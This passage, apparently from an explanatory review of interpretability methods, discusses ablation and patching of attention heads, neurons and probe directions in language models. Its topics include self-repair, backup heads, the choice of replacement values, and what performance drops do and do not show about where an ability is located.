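Rushing and Nanda then ablated single heads on general text, including a million tokens from the training data of the model Pythia-1B. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair. The repair was partial on average and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct token's score.

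One of the mechanisms they found involves no other head or neuron. The normalization step just before the logits divides the residual-stream vector by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter. The divisor falls to S′, which scales up everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

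Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. More than half of the head's contribution is restored, although no other component changed its output. For one head of Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the tokens tested under resample ablation and on all of them under zero ablation.

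Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling contributes around 30%, but they describe the figure once as a share of the head's direct effect and once as a share of the self-repair. They capped the values at 0 and 100% to handle extreme cases and advise reading the number as a rough indication.

Another mechanism resembles copy suppression but works through neurons. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. A few neurons can account for much of this compensation at a time. In Llama-7B, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP block compensated for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. However, the neurons involved vary with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated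 most on more than 16% of tokens.

These percentages have different denominators and come from different models, so they can't be added together. The mechanisms also imply different things about where a skill is. A backup that copies the name is evidence that a second component can do the job. A suppressing head that weakens, or a smaller divisor, hides the damage just as well without showing that any other component has the skill.

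### Whether models repair themselves on purpose

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that the models they studied had learned to repair themselves, but the discovery about rescaling made them doubt it. Ablation puts a model into states that no real text would produce, and some of what looks like repair may be a side effect of that. They recommend either holding the divisor fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

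They propose a more ordinary explanation for the backups. Several heads in different layers may be able to do the same job. The first one to do it leaves a sign in the residual stream that the job is done, and later heads then do something else. If an experimenter removes the early head, that sign is missing, so a later head does the job.

Some evidence supports the view that backup name movers are themselves name movers that usually act after the others, and that "backup" describes their role in one task. These heads sometimes move names on general text, with no part of the network removed. They also start moving names when an experimenter feeds them the version of the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

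Rushing and Nanda report, from informal observation, that induction heads and the heads that feed them don't seem to have backups. They suggest that some jobs may be too basic, or too complicated, for several heads to share.

### Why a backup can look idle in the intact model

A researcher might hope to find backups without removing anything first, by looking for small signs of activity. Gong and colleagues prove that this can fail. Their proof uses a network much like the version of the two-component example in which B responds:

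logits = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

Here w is the push towards the right answer, q is 1 when the primary component is present and 0 when absent, and b is the backup's activation. A second candidate, n, is also active but connects to nothing. Both activations are 1.

While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Removing b changes nothing, and neither does nudging it slightly, because the effect of a nudge is proportional to 1 − q. Removing or nudging n also changes nothing. The two candidates therefore have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, so any score based on these quantities must rank them equally. Once the primary component is removed, q is 0 and the bracket equals b. Removing b then destroys the answer, while removing n still changes nothing.

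The missing information is in the interactions. For two components,

interaction(A, B) = drop(A and B) − drop(A) − drop(B)

For a larger set, the interaction is the joint drop minus the separate drops and minus the interactions within every smaller group. By rearranging these definitions, Gong and colleagues show that

drop from B once A is gone = drop from B alone + interaction(A, B)

If the removed set has three members, as with the name movers, the right-hand side has seven interaction terms: B with each member, B with each pair, and B with all three. Removing B from the damaged model gives their sum, so a researcher doesn't have to measure them separately.

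### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues turn this result into a search method, conditional co-ablation. The researcher names a primary set, such as the three name movers, and the method scores every other head:

score = size of the head's effect with the primary set removed − size of its effect in the intact model

To measure the effect of removing a head, the method takes the variance of the resulting logit changes across the whole vocabulary. It weights each token by its probability in the intact model. If all logits shift equally, the effect size is correctly zero, because the model's probabilities stay the same. Subtracting the head's effect in the intact model excludes heads that matter equally whether or not the model is intact. Scoring the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small takes 283 evaluations over the prompts.

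The eight backups that Wang and colleagues had identified served as the answer key. Gong and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, with 0.5 expected from guessing.

| Method | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method on the intact model | 0.665 |
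| Effect of removing the head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation (growth between the two states) | 0.941 |

A good score might reflect the amount of damage rather than which heads were removed. To check, the team searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, harm to the task and size of effect on the output. When the team removed these sets instead of the name movers, the method found the backups with a score of only 0.40, worse than guessing, which shows that the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

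The ranking is less precise than a score of 0.941 might imply. Only eight of the 141 candidates are backups, and the method's top eight contained four of them. The proof is also narrow, covering only information about one component at a time. Gong and colleagues reached 0.93 without removing anything, by ranking heads on how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the name movers, so in practice an intact model can contain strong hints about its backups.

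The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues picked the backups by how they behaved after the name movers were removed. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second answer key of five heads that attend to and copy the right name but contribute little in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this key, and single ablation scored 0.444.

The evidence from other settings is weaker. Twelve further tests each used a different combination of sentence form and removed heads. The score correlated positively with measured repair in eleven of them, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The team also tested eight other models, for which no one has an established list of backup heads to check against. In each, they removed four induction heads together with ten more heads chosen by the method. This always did more damage than adding ten random heads, but averaged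 over model families, the best gradient method on the intact model did about as well.

### Activation patching has the same problem

Patching does not avoid interactions between components. According to Gong and colleagues, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the patching effect of a single component includes pairwise and higher-order interactions whenever its role depends on other components.

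The two-component example makes this concrete. Take the version in which B writes only when A is missing, and suppose that a corrupted output counts as a missing one. Pasting a corrupted A into a good run leaves the margin at 1, because B takes over, so the measured effect of A is zero. Pasting a good A into a fully corrupted run raises the margin from −1 to 1, so the effect is 2. The gap between the two results is

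[margin(A, B) − margin(B only)] − [margin(A only) − margin(neither)] = 0 − 2 = −2

This has the same size as the interaction between A and B, and the same algebra holds for any two components. If patching in the two directions gives different results, the difference measures how much the components depend on each other. A single patching effect doesn't measure the share of the skill that one component holds.

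### What a small or a large drop can mean

A small drop doesn't show that a component is idle. The name movers supply nearly all of the margin in the intact model, yet removing them reduces it by about a tenth. When Wang and colleagues removed any single MLP block after the first, the model still did well at the task, but when they removed all of the blocks after the first, it could no longer do the task. Some of the many layers whose loss seemed harmless in the layer-removal studies described earlier may also contribute to performance but have substitutes.

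A circuit that leaves out the backups can also perform almost as well as the full model when every head outside the circuit is disabled. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit of this kind, and it came within 0.1 of the full model's margin. They detected the omission only by removing the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. The circuit then did much worse, because the model still had its backups. Their own 26-head circuit did better on most of these tests but failed when they searched for the heads whose removal would produce the largest gap between circuit and model, so it is probably incomplete as well.

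A large drop may show only that no other heads can take over. In the measurements by Gong and colleagues, removing the S-inhibition heads lowered the margin by 1.31, and removing the induction heads lowered it by 1.34. Each drop was more than four times the drop from removing the name movers. The cliff rule would place the skill of naming the indirect object in heads that mainly signal which name to avoid. Removing them probably does more harm because the name movers and the backups both rely on that signal, and no later head can reconstruct it.

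The size of a drop thus depends on both how much a component contributes and how well the rest of the model can do without it. When removing layer 23 makes Qwen's arithmetic fail, the drop is equally consistent with layer 23 doing most of the arithmetic and with several layers sharing the work, if only layer 23 has no substitute.

Removing components in pairs would help to separate these possibilities, though even GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads. A researcher who already suspects one component can save much of this work by removing it first and then testing the others. In GPT-2 small, removing just one name mover before the search ranked the backups as well as removing all three did.

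## True-or-false neurons and the value that replaces them

In GPT-2 small, the value that replaces a name mover's output partly determines how later heads respond to its loss. In the preprint *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose a scale for how strong a signal each replacement value sends. They developed it on four language models that judge whether statements are true.

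### The neurons behind the verdict

The team tested versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model labeled statements "True" or "False". Every true statement, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". For each model, the team kept only the pairs that the model labeled correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs, and scored the answers by logit margin.

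The team searched the weights for units that raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake". Most of these units are neurons, and the rest are mainly parts of attention heads. They then replaced each unit's activation (the number it produces for a given text) with its activation on the partner statement. One neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models stood out. Swapping the activations of these core neurons lowered the total margin on a pair by 52.7 to 56.6%.

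A swap removes the signal for the right answer and also inserts the signal for the wrong one. If the margin changes in proportion to the signal, each of these causes half of the loss, so removing the right signal alone would reduce the margin by only 26 to 28%. The loss therefore does not mean that the core neurons hold more than half of the ability to tell true from false. In the three models for which the team reports true and false statements separately, the average margin after the swap still favoured the right answer on both.

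### A scale for replacement values

Ahmad and colleagues place any replacement value on a scale by comparing it with the neuron's activations on a statement and on its partner:

dose = 2(m − v) / D

v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint of the two activations, and D is the activation on the partner minus the activation on the statement itself. A dose of +1 gives the neuron's normal signal, 0 gives no information about which answer is right, and −1 gives the signal of the opposite answer.

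Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. Then m = 5 and D = 4 − 6 = −2. Setting the neuron to 5 gives a dose of 0, but setting it to zero gives

dose = 2(5 − 0) / (−2) = −5

which is five times the signal of the opposite answer. A lower activation in this neuron points to "False", and zero is far lower than the false statement itself produces. If the model now judges the true statement to be false, the cause is a false message as well as a missing one.

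On the false partner, D is +2, so the same zero gives a dose of +5 and strengthens the right answer. To see the effect on a test, suppose each unit of dose adds 1 to the margin and the rest of the model contributes 3.

| Neuron's activation | Dose on the true / false statement | Margin on the true / false statement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (6 on true, 4 on false) | +1 / +1 | 4 / 4 | 100% |
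| Swapped (4 on true, 6 on false) | −1 / −1 | 2 / 2 | 100% |
| 5 on both | 0 / 0 | 3 / 3 | 100% |
| 0 on both | −5 / +5 | −2 / 8 | 50% |

With the neuron at zero, the model answers "False" to everything, and accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing. A researcher could easily mistake this for a loss of the ability to judge statements. The average margin is 3, the same as when the neuron is set to 5 and every answer is right. Scoring true and false statements separately would reveal the problem.

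These numbers are invented, and in real models the effect levels off at extreme doses. But Ahmad and colleagues point out that neurons specialized for a task rarely have a midpoint of zero. In the three models with separate results, the average verdict reversed only between doses of −1 and −3. Zero ablation can therefore cause a failure that removing the neuron's signal would not cause.

Mean ablation does better on average. If a test has as many true statements as false ones, the doses average about 0, though the dose on a single pair can be far from 0. Suppose the mean over all statements is 5.5 and the activations on one pair are 5.1 and 4.9. D is only −0.2, so the dose on the true statement is 2(5 − 5.5)/(−0.2) = +5. Doses in the team's data reached a similar size, 5.1. The scale exaggerates the disturbance in such cases, since the neuron's activation in the example has risen by only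 0.4.

In resample ablation, the dose depends on which statement the replacement comes from. Another true statement gives a dose near +1, which changes little, and a false one gives a dose near −1. The doses again average about 0, but almost no single run has a dose near 0. If the replacements come from general text, on which the neuron may be almost inactive, the result is close to zero ablation with some added noise.

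### Counterweights and relays

The core neurons feed later units, and the team measured how 81 of these respond. They held the core at a chosen dose, then swapped one later unit's activation for its value on the partner statement, with the core at the same dose there. The resulting fall in the margin is the unit's contribution. It is positive if the unit supports the right answer and negative if it opposes it. Between doses of −1 and +1, the contributions lay close to a straight line:

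contribution = own part + slope × dose

A unit's own part is what it contributes when the core carries no signal. A unit is a relay if its slope is positive, meaning it passes the core's signal on, and a counterweight if its slope is negative, meaning it opposes that signal.

For example, one neuron in Mistral raises the logit of "false". Its own part is about −0.39 and its slope about −0.40.

| Dose on the core | Contribution of the Mistral neuron |
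|---|---|
| +1 (normal signal) | −0.79 |
| 0 (no signal) | −0.39 |
| −1 (opposite signal) | +0.01 |

Removing the core's signal raises this neuron's contribution by 0.40, which would look like compensation in an ablation experiment. But at a dose of 0 the neuron still opposes the right answer, half as strongly as in the intact model. Some counterweights switch from opposing the right answer to supporting it within this range. A Gemma neuron that raises the logit of "wrong" opposed the right answer by 1.42 on true statements in the intact model and supported it by 0.47 after a full swap, which offset about 17% of the margin lost. Other counterweights support the right answer even in the intact model, but less than they would without the core's signal.

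Of the 81 units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. Ahmad and colleagues count these 68 as following the linear law, though a reliable slope does not show that the response is straight. To test whether it is, they fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict contributions at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65 to 91% of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model. A slightly curved line fitted about six times better by their measure of squared error, so the response is smooth and nearly straight but not exactly linear. Beyond −1, most responses level off.

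### Whether the opposition was there before the ablation

Ahmad and colleagues use the law to dispute an older view of self-repair. By their account, Rushing and Nanda found the process noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have a single mechanism, already at work in the intact model. Counterweights always push against the core's signal, and they push less when an ablation weakens that signal. The copy-suppressing heads in GPT-2 small behave this way, and the preprint extends the idea to self-repair in general.

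Several results support this reading. In the intact versions of Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, 31 of the tested units already opposed the right answer. The measured responses changed steadily, whereas a backup that switched on only after a certain amount of damage would give a flat line and then a rise. The same units also responded in the base models, so instruction tuning did not create them.

The weights provide further evidence, since units whose input weights align more closely with the core's output weights tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The team can calculate this alignment without running the model, which suggests that the connection is part of the trained network and not a by-product of the intervention. However, the alignment does not distinguish counterweights from relays, and it predicts the size of a unit's contribution in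 the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope.

The team repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small's name task, treating two of the three name movers as the core. Seven of ten later heads fit the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five that the preprint lists as backups. The main copy-suppressing head had the steepest slope, −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next steepest.

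A negative slope alone doesn't show that a unit opposed anything before the ablation. The backup in Gong and colleagues' proof also responds linearly, but it contributes nothing in the intact network. The slope test would classify such a unit as a counterweight even though it is a true standby. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out such standbys.

The claim of a single mechanism is also too strong for ordinary ablations. Rescaling by the final normalization step explained at most 4.5% of the response in the units checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for self-repair. But swapping an activation doesn't necessarily shorten the residual-stream vector, as deletion usually does, and the preprint itself treats rescaling as a cause of self-repair after deletion.

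The team also tested the four large models on only one task, with a one-word answer, and chose units for their links to words about truth, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold elsewhere. The scale also requires a partner input with the opposite answer, and the ordinary text in which Rushing and Nanda studied many heads has none. The results are good evidence that much of the apparent repair in the true-or-false task is weakened opposition, but weaker evidence that all self-repair is.

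### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, offer a method that needs no matched partner. They distinguish two ways a replacement value can harm performance. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information. The new value may make the model treat one input as another, as when a neuron set to 4 marks a true statement as false, or it may conflict with information in other components and lead to activations that never arose in training.

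Only deletion reflects what the component contributed, so Li and Janson look for the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average loss between the predictions with the component set to a and the predictions of the intact model

The average is over the inputs of the task being studied. No formula gives a*, so they start from the component's mean and adjust the value in small steps that reduce the loss.

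No replacement chosen without regard to the input does less harm on average than a*. Zero and mean ablation each insert one constant, and a* is the constant with the lowest average loss. Resample ablation draws from many values, so its average loss is an average of the losses those values would cause as constants, which can't be lower than the loss under a*. All these methods remove everything the component carried about the particular input, so any damage beyond that under a* must come from spoofing. In the worked example, the best constant is 5 if the test has equal numbers of true and false statements.

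Li and Janson applied the method to each attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small on the name task. They also ranked the components by a more careful ablation, which takes each replacement from the same sentence with different names, and compared the other rankings with that one.

| Replacement | Damage under the best constant, as a share of damage under this method (median component) | Rank correlation with the matched-sentence ablation |
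|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.59 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.83 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.83 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.91 |

For the median component, nearly 90% of the damage under zero ablation came from the inserted value. Zero ablation also ranked the components quite differently from the matched-sentence method, so a researcher could not correct the error by scaling every score down by the same factor.

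The choice of method also changed how well the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand compared with other circuits. Under the other ablation methods, a search algorithm found smaller circuits that did about 84% less damage than the hand-built one. Under the best constants, the best circuit of the same size did only 29% less damage. Li and Janson infer that the damage measured for the hand-built circuit under the older methods probably included the effects of spoofing by the removed parts.

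In a separate experiment on factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, they hid the subject of a sentence and then restored the original outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at the last token. When they hid the subject with random noise, the best group of layers recovered 20.2% of the lost probability. When they hid it with an optimized constant, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%, while groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered only 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% with noise. Recall therefore looked much more localized with the constant, for the same facts and model. This doesn't establish that the constant gives the more accurate result, because nobody knows where GPT-2 XL stores these facts.

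The best constant can also mislead, because it can carry information that all the test inputs share. If 90% of the statements on a test are true, it will push the model towards "True", and the model may keep most of its score without any information from the component. Backups can also hide the component's loss, as they can under any ablation. Li and Janson accept that some spoofing may remain, because every value a component can take may convey something to the rest of the model.

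### The case for resampling

"Causal Scrubbing", which introduces a method for testing explanations of what a model computes, favors resample ablation. Its first objection to using zero or the mean is that the component may never produce those values. If the neuron in the worked example is always near 4 or near 6, its mean of 5 is as artificial as zero. The same objection applies to a dose of 0 and to the best constant.

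They also argue that a constant can change the score for reasons unrelated to the component's role. Suppose a model estimates a quantity, and setting one component to its mean raises every estimate, even though the component is irrelevant to the inputs being tested. If the estimates were already too high, the ablation makes them worse and the component looks important. If they were too low, the ablation improves them and the component looks harmful.

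Their remaining objection is that replacing a module's output with a constant removes variation the model may depend on. Their example is a network with three modules, trained with parts randomly switched off. It normally uses the first two and falls back on the third only when the second is off. Setting the second module's output to zero triggers the fallback, so performance hardly changes and the module looks useless. Resampling replaces that output with one the module produced for a different input. Because this output looks normal, the fallback stays off and performance drops.

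Li and Janson would attribute part of that drop to spoofing, since the second module now supplies information about a different input. The two teams mostly guard against opposite errors. Causal scrubbing tests claims that a component does not matter, and an ablation that is too gentle could fail to reveal the component's role. A location claim based on a performance cliff can instead be wrong because the ablation does harm of its own, so the least harmful constant is the safer choice.

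### Choosing a replacement value

| Replacement | What it can test | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Whether the model works without any of the component's output, including a part that never varies | Whether the harm comes from lost information or from an unfamiliar value |
| Mean | Whether the model needs the output to vary between inputs | Whether the mean misleads the model on particular inputs |
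| Resample | Whether it matters which input the output comes from | How much of the harm comes from false information |
| Value from a matched partner (dose −1) | Whether the component's signal can shift the answer | What losing the signal would cost on its own |
| Midpoint of a matched pair (dose 0) | What the signal that separates two answers contributes | Anything about tasks without matched pairs |
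| Best constant | How much harm is unavoidable when the output carries nothing about the particular input | What the component contributes equally to every input, and whether backups hide its loss |

Comparing two replacements can be more informative than using either alone. For the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, comparing zero ablation with mean ablation showed that the model needed a constant, not information about the text. Nepal and colleagues only zeroed the layers that seemed to carry mathematics. The dose scale does not apply to their experiment, because a word problem has no single opposite answer, but the best constant could still be used. If Qwen kept most of its accuracy with layer 23's contribution fixed at such a constant, the sudden drop in accuracy from zeroing the layer would be poor evidence that it calculates anything about the particular problem.

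## Small networks that fail while the information is still there

Fixing a layer's output at the least harmful constant limits the damage that the ablation itself adds. If performance still collapses, the network may have lost information it needs, or the information may still be there in a form that later layers don't use. Two single-author preprints from 2026 describe attempts to tell these cases apart in small networks trained on tasks with a known solution.

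### Deleting the direction a probe reads

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained transformers and four other kinds of network on simple tasks. In one task, the network reads a string of brackets and outputs, after each one, how many are still open, so the correct outputs for "( [ ] (" are 1, 2, 1 and 2. In another, called parity, it reads zeros and ones and outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. The networks have four layers, and each token's vector has 128 entries.

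To check whether a layer's vectors contain the answer, Jiang fitted linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies the entries of a vector by weights, adds up the products and bases its answer on the total. Scaled to length 1, the weights define a direction w, which an experimenter can delete from every vector h:

h′ = h − (h · w) w

This ablation removes everything along w and leaves the other 127 dimensions unchanged. As with any other ablation, researchers often interpret the resulting drop in performance as a measure of how much the network depends on the information the probe decoded.

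On the bracket task, the networks lost close to a third of their accuracy after this deletion. Jiang then fitted a new probe to the vectors that remained. In the transformer's first layer, the new probe still read the number of open brackets with 100% accuracy, as the old one had. Refitted probes also recovered their accuracy after Jiang deleted all ten directions the original probe used to distinguish the eleven possible answers. Across all tasks, deleting one direction changed a refitted probe's accuracy by more than 0.02 in only two of the 60 training runs.

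The network does depend on the deleted direction, since deleting random directions that carried about as much of the vectors' variation lowered accuracy by at most 0.4%. The exact size of the drop is less certain, because an appendix lists losses of 64 to 69% for two of the bracket networks and Jiang doesn't explain the difference.

The refitted probe shows that the layer still contains enough information to produce the answer, but the layer may not store the answer itself. The number of open brackets equals the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. If a layer holds those two counts separately, a probe can subtract one from the other.

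### Two copies of one answer

Jiang explains the result with a layer that has only two entries. The answer y is 0 or 1, and the layer holds it twice, so h = (y, y). If the probe uses only the first entry, deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y).

| Deleted | Vector when y = 1 | Refitted probe | Network that uses the first entry | Network that uses the second entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 1) | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
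| First copy | (0, 1) | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Both copies | (0, 0) | Fails | Fails | Fails |

If the first copy is deleted, a network that uses the first entry fails even though the layer still holds the answer. It has lost access to the information, much as a split-brain patient can recognize an object but not name it. A network that uses the second entry is unharmed, although it needs y just as much. Neither result shows whether the network needs y, because y is still available in both cases. The bracket networks behaved like the first network, and the parity networks, which lost less than 5%, behaved like the second.

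The example depends on the probe's using only one copy. A probe that weights both entries equally has the direction (1, 1)/√2, and deleting that direction removes both copies at once:

(1, 1) − √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 0)

*LEACE* (2023), which presents a method for erasing information from vectors, proves in general that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average vector is the same for every answer. In the example, the averages are (0, 0) for y = 0 and (1, 1) for y = 1. Deleting the first entry leaves (0, 0) and (0, 1), which still differ, while deleting the diagonal makes them equal. One deletion can therefore hide a yes-or-no answer from linear probes, but the direction that a fitted probe uses is often the wrong one to delete.

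### Deleting everything a linear probe can find

Jiang's remedy is to repeat the deletion. The procedure fits a probe, deletes its direction, fits another probe to what is left, and continues until no probe beats guessing or it reaches a limit. The limit was 100 directions in the small networks and 256 in two pretrained models, Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M, which updates a running memory instead of using attention. Jiang then deleted all these directions together while the network ran, and compared the damage with that from the same number of random directions. The loss is measured on a scale that allows for guessing:

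loss = (intact accuracy − accuracy after deletion) / (intact accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

Guessing scores 50% on parity, so a fall from 99% to 55.4% is a loss of 43.6/49, or 0.89.

In the small networks, the method reversed the verdict on parity and on a third task, which involves combining permutations. Deleting one direction had cost at most 0.05. Repeated removal cost between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, and random directions cost less than 0.04. The pretrained models, which Jiang had fine-tuned on the same tasks, gave these results:

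| Model and task | Largest loss from one direction, at any layer | Loss from repeated removal | Loss from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, parity | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 0.002 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-160M, brackets | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Mamba-130M, brackets | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

On parity, deleting only one direction would have led a researcher to conclude that the models hardly used the information the probe decoded. The bracket results are harder to interpret, especially for Pythia, because 256 directions are a third of its 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random already harms the model considerably.

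The losses also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity. Only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs reached chance level before the limit, so most of these erasures were incomplete.

Repeated removal can also delete too much. By the rule in *LEACE*, one well-chosen direction is enough to hide parity from linear probes, and ten are enough for the bracket task. If a procedure needs to delete a hundred or more, many of those directions may carry other information that the network needs, so needing that many doesn't mean the network keeps a hundred copies of the answer.

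Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that this happens in BERT, an older language model. They removed information about each word's grammatical role and measured how well the model still predicted words. Besides repeated removal and LEACE, they tried mean projection, which deletes the directions that separate the average vectors for each role.

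| Method | Directions deleted | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after deleting as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.1% | – |
| Repeated removal | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

Repeated removal nearly destroyed the model's ability to predict words, but random deletions did even more harm, so this is not evidence that the model needs grammar. The more precise methods show that grammatical information does help, but by 7 to 15 percentage points rather than 85. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the model the correct grammatical labels again, accuracy rose to about 97% after either precise method but only to 87% after repeated removal, which had evidently deleted other useful information.

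Jiang's parity results hold up much better than the BERT results when compared with random directions. But that comparison controls only for the number of directions deleted, and Jiang doesn't report results for mean projection or for a test that puts the answer back. By the criteria in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), a removal should be complete, leaving nothing of the target, and selective, leaving everything else alone. The study found that changing a property to a different value is more reliable than deleting it.

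### The most readable layer and the most fragile one

One might expect deletion to do most harm in the layer where a probe reads the answer best. Jiang tested this on the bracket task by deleting one direction at a time in each layer of three pretrained models. (The layer numbers start at 0.)

| Model | Layer with the best probe | Loss there | Layer with the largest loss | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
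| Pythia-160M | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |

A researcher trying to locate bracket counting in Mamba would choose layer 23 using probes but layer 19 using the largest drop. The contrast is weaker in Pythia-160M, where probes are at or near their best from layer 6 onwards, so the exact position of their peak means little. The finding doesn't extend to parity, where the best probe and the largest drop are both at layer 11 in Pythia-160M, and Mamba has no layer where the probe's direction clearly matters.

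In Mamba's last layers, deleting the direction a probe uses can have little effect even though the answer is plainly present. Jiang copied the whole vector at layer 22 from one run into another, at the position where the model gives its answer. Only one more block followed, and the copy moved the logits 98% of the way to those of the first run, so the vector as a whole nearly determined the answer. At the next layer, deleting the direction the probe used lowered performance by less than 1%.

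### Information that a linear probe misses

Even complete erasure by this method hides the answer only from linear probes. Suppose a and y are each 1 or −1 at random, and the layer holds the pair (a, a × y). The average vector is (0, 0) for both values of y, so a linear probe can only guess. But a later MLP block could learn to multiply the two entries, which gives a × a × y = y.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that when two groups have equal averages, a linear probe can't succeed by the usual measures of training error, but a linear score can still rank examples better than chance. For example, one group might always score 0, while an equally large group scores 1 three-quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both average 0, but a cutoff at 0.5 would classify seven in eight examples correctly.

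One of Jiang's parity networks, a small Mamba, may have retained information that the probe missed. After 23 directions were removed from its last layer, a new probe scored 51.4%, close to guessing, but the network performed as well as before. Since no block followed that layer, the altered vector must still have contained the answer in some form. Before the removal, a more flexible, nonlinear probe had improved on the linear one by less than one percentage point in the layers that mattered most, but a test on intact vectors can't show what remains after directions are removed.

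### Two rules and one lookup

Khemais studied a different kind of lost access in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*. Small four-layer transformers learned to look up values in a short list of pairs. A marker showed whether the next symbol was the key itself (a plain question) or a fixed substitute for it (a coded question). For example, the list might be 3→7, 5→2 and 1→4, with a code that replaces 3 with 5 and 1 with 3.

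| Question | Right rule | Answer | Wrong rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 3 | Look up 3 | 7 | Decode 3 to 1, look up 1 | 4 |
| Coded 5 | Decode 5 to 3, look up 3 | 7 | Look up 5 | 2 |

Each wrong rule gives a different answer, so the errors show which rule the network is still following. In one network, copying the first MLP block's output from one kind of question to the other changed the answer 85% of the time. When Khemais instead ablated the block by editing its weights, 57% of answers stayed correct, 42% followed the wrong rule, and fewer than 1% did neither.

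The lookup survived the ablation. If it had been destroyed, leaving the network to pick one of the three listed values at random, about a third of the answers would have been the value that neither rule gives. The score of 57% is close to what the network would get by choosing between the rules at random, which suggests it had mostly lost the ability to choose between them. These errors could also come from damage to the decoding step, since a network that fails to decode will look up the coded symbol directly.

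Another network gives clearer evidence. Without one attention head, it wrongly decoded 93% of the plain questions but still answered 96% of the coded ones correctly. Both decoding and lookup still worked, so the network had lost only the ability to tell when to decode.

### Why patching and deletion measure different things

Khemais gives a formal reason why patching and deletion can disagree about a component. Let a score decide which rule the network applies, with a positive score for plain questions and a negative one for coded questions. Each component adds something to the score. If it adds p on a plain question and c on a coded one, then on the coded question

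- patching in its output from the plain question changes the score by p − c, the contrast between the two inputs;
- deleting it changes the score by −c, its absolute level on that input.

Either number can be large while the other is small. When intact, both networks below score 2 on the plain question and −1 on the coded one. The first network is Khemais's example.

| Component | Adds on plain / coded | Coded score after patching | Coded score after deletion |
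|---|---|---|---|
| One of two identical components that make up the whole score | 1 / −0.5 | 0.5 (rule changes) | −0.5 (rule stays) |
| A component with a constant output, in a network whose other parts add 6 / 3 | −4 / −4 | −1 (rule stays) | 3 (rule changes) |

In the first network, patching either component is enough to switch the rule, but deleting either one alone isn't. This doesn't require a backup component to respond to the deletion. In the second, deleting the component makes the network treat a coded question as plain, although the component carries no information about which kind of question it is. Llama-7B has a real example of a component with a high level and little contrast, a nearly constant signal whose removal ruins almost everything the model does.

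The difference applies to zero ablation and to weight edits that delete a contribution. If plain and coded questions are equally common, mean ablation has half the effect of patching, so it changes the coded score by 0.75 when applied to the first component and not at all when applied to the second.

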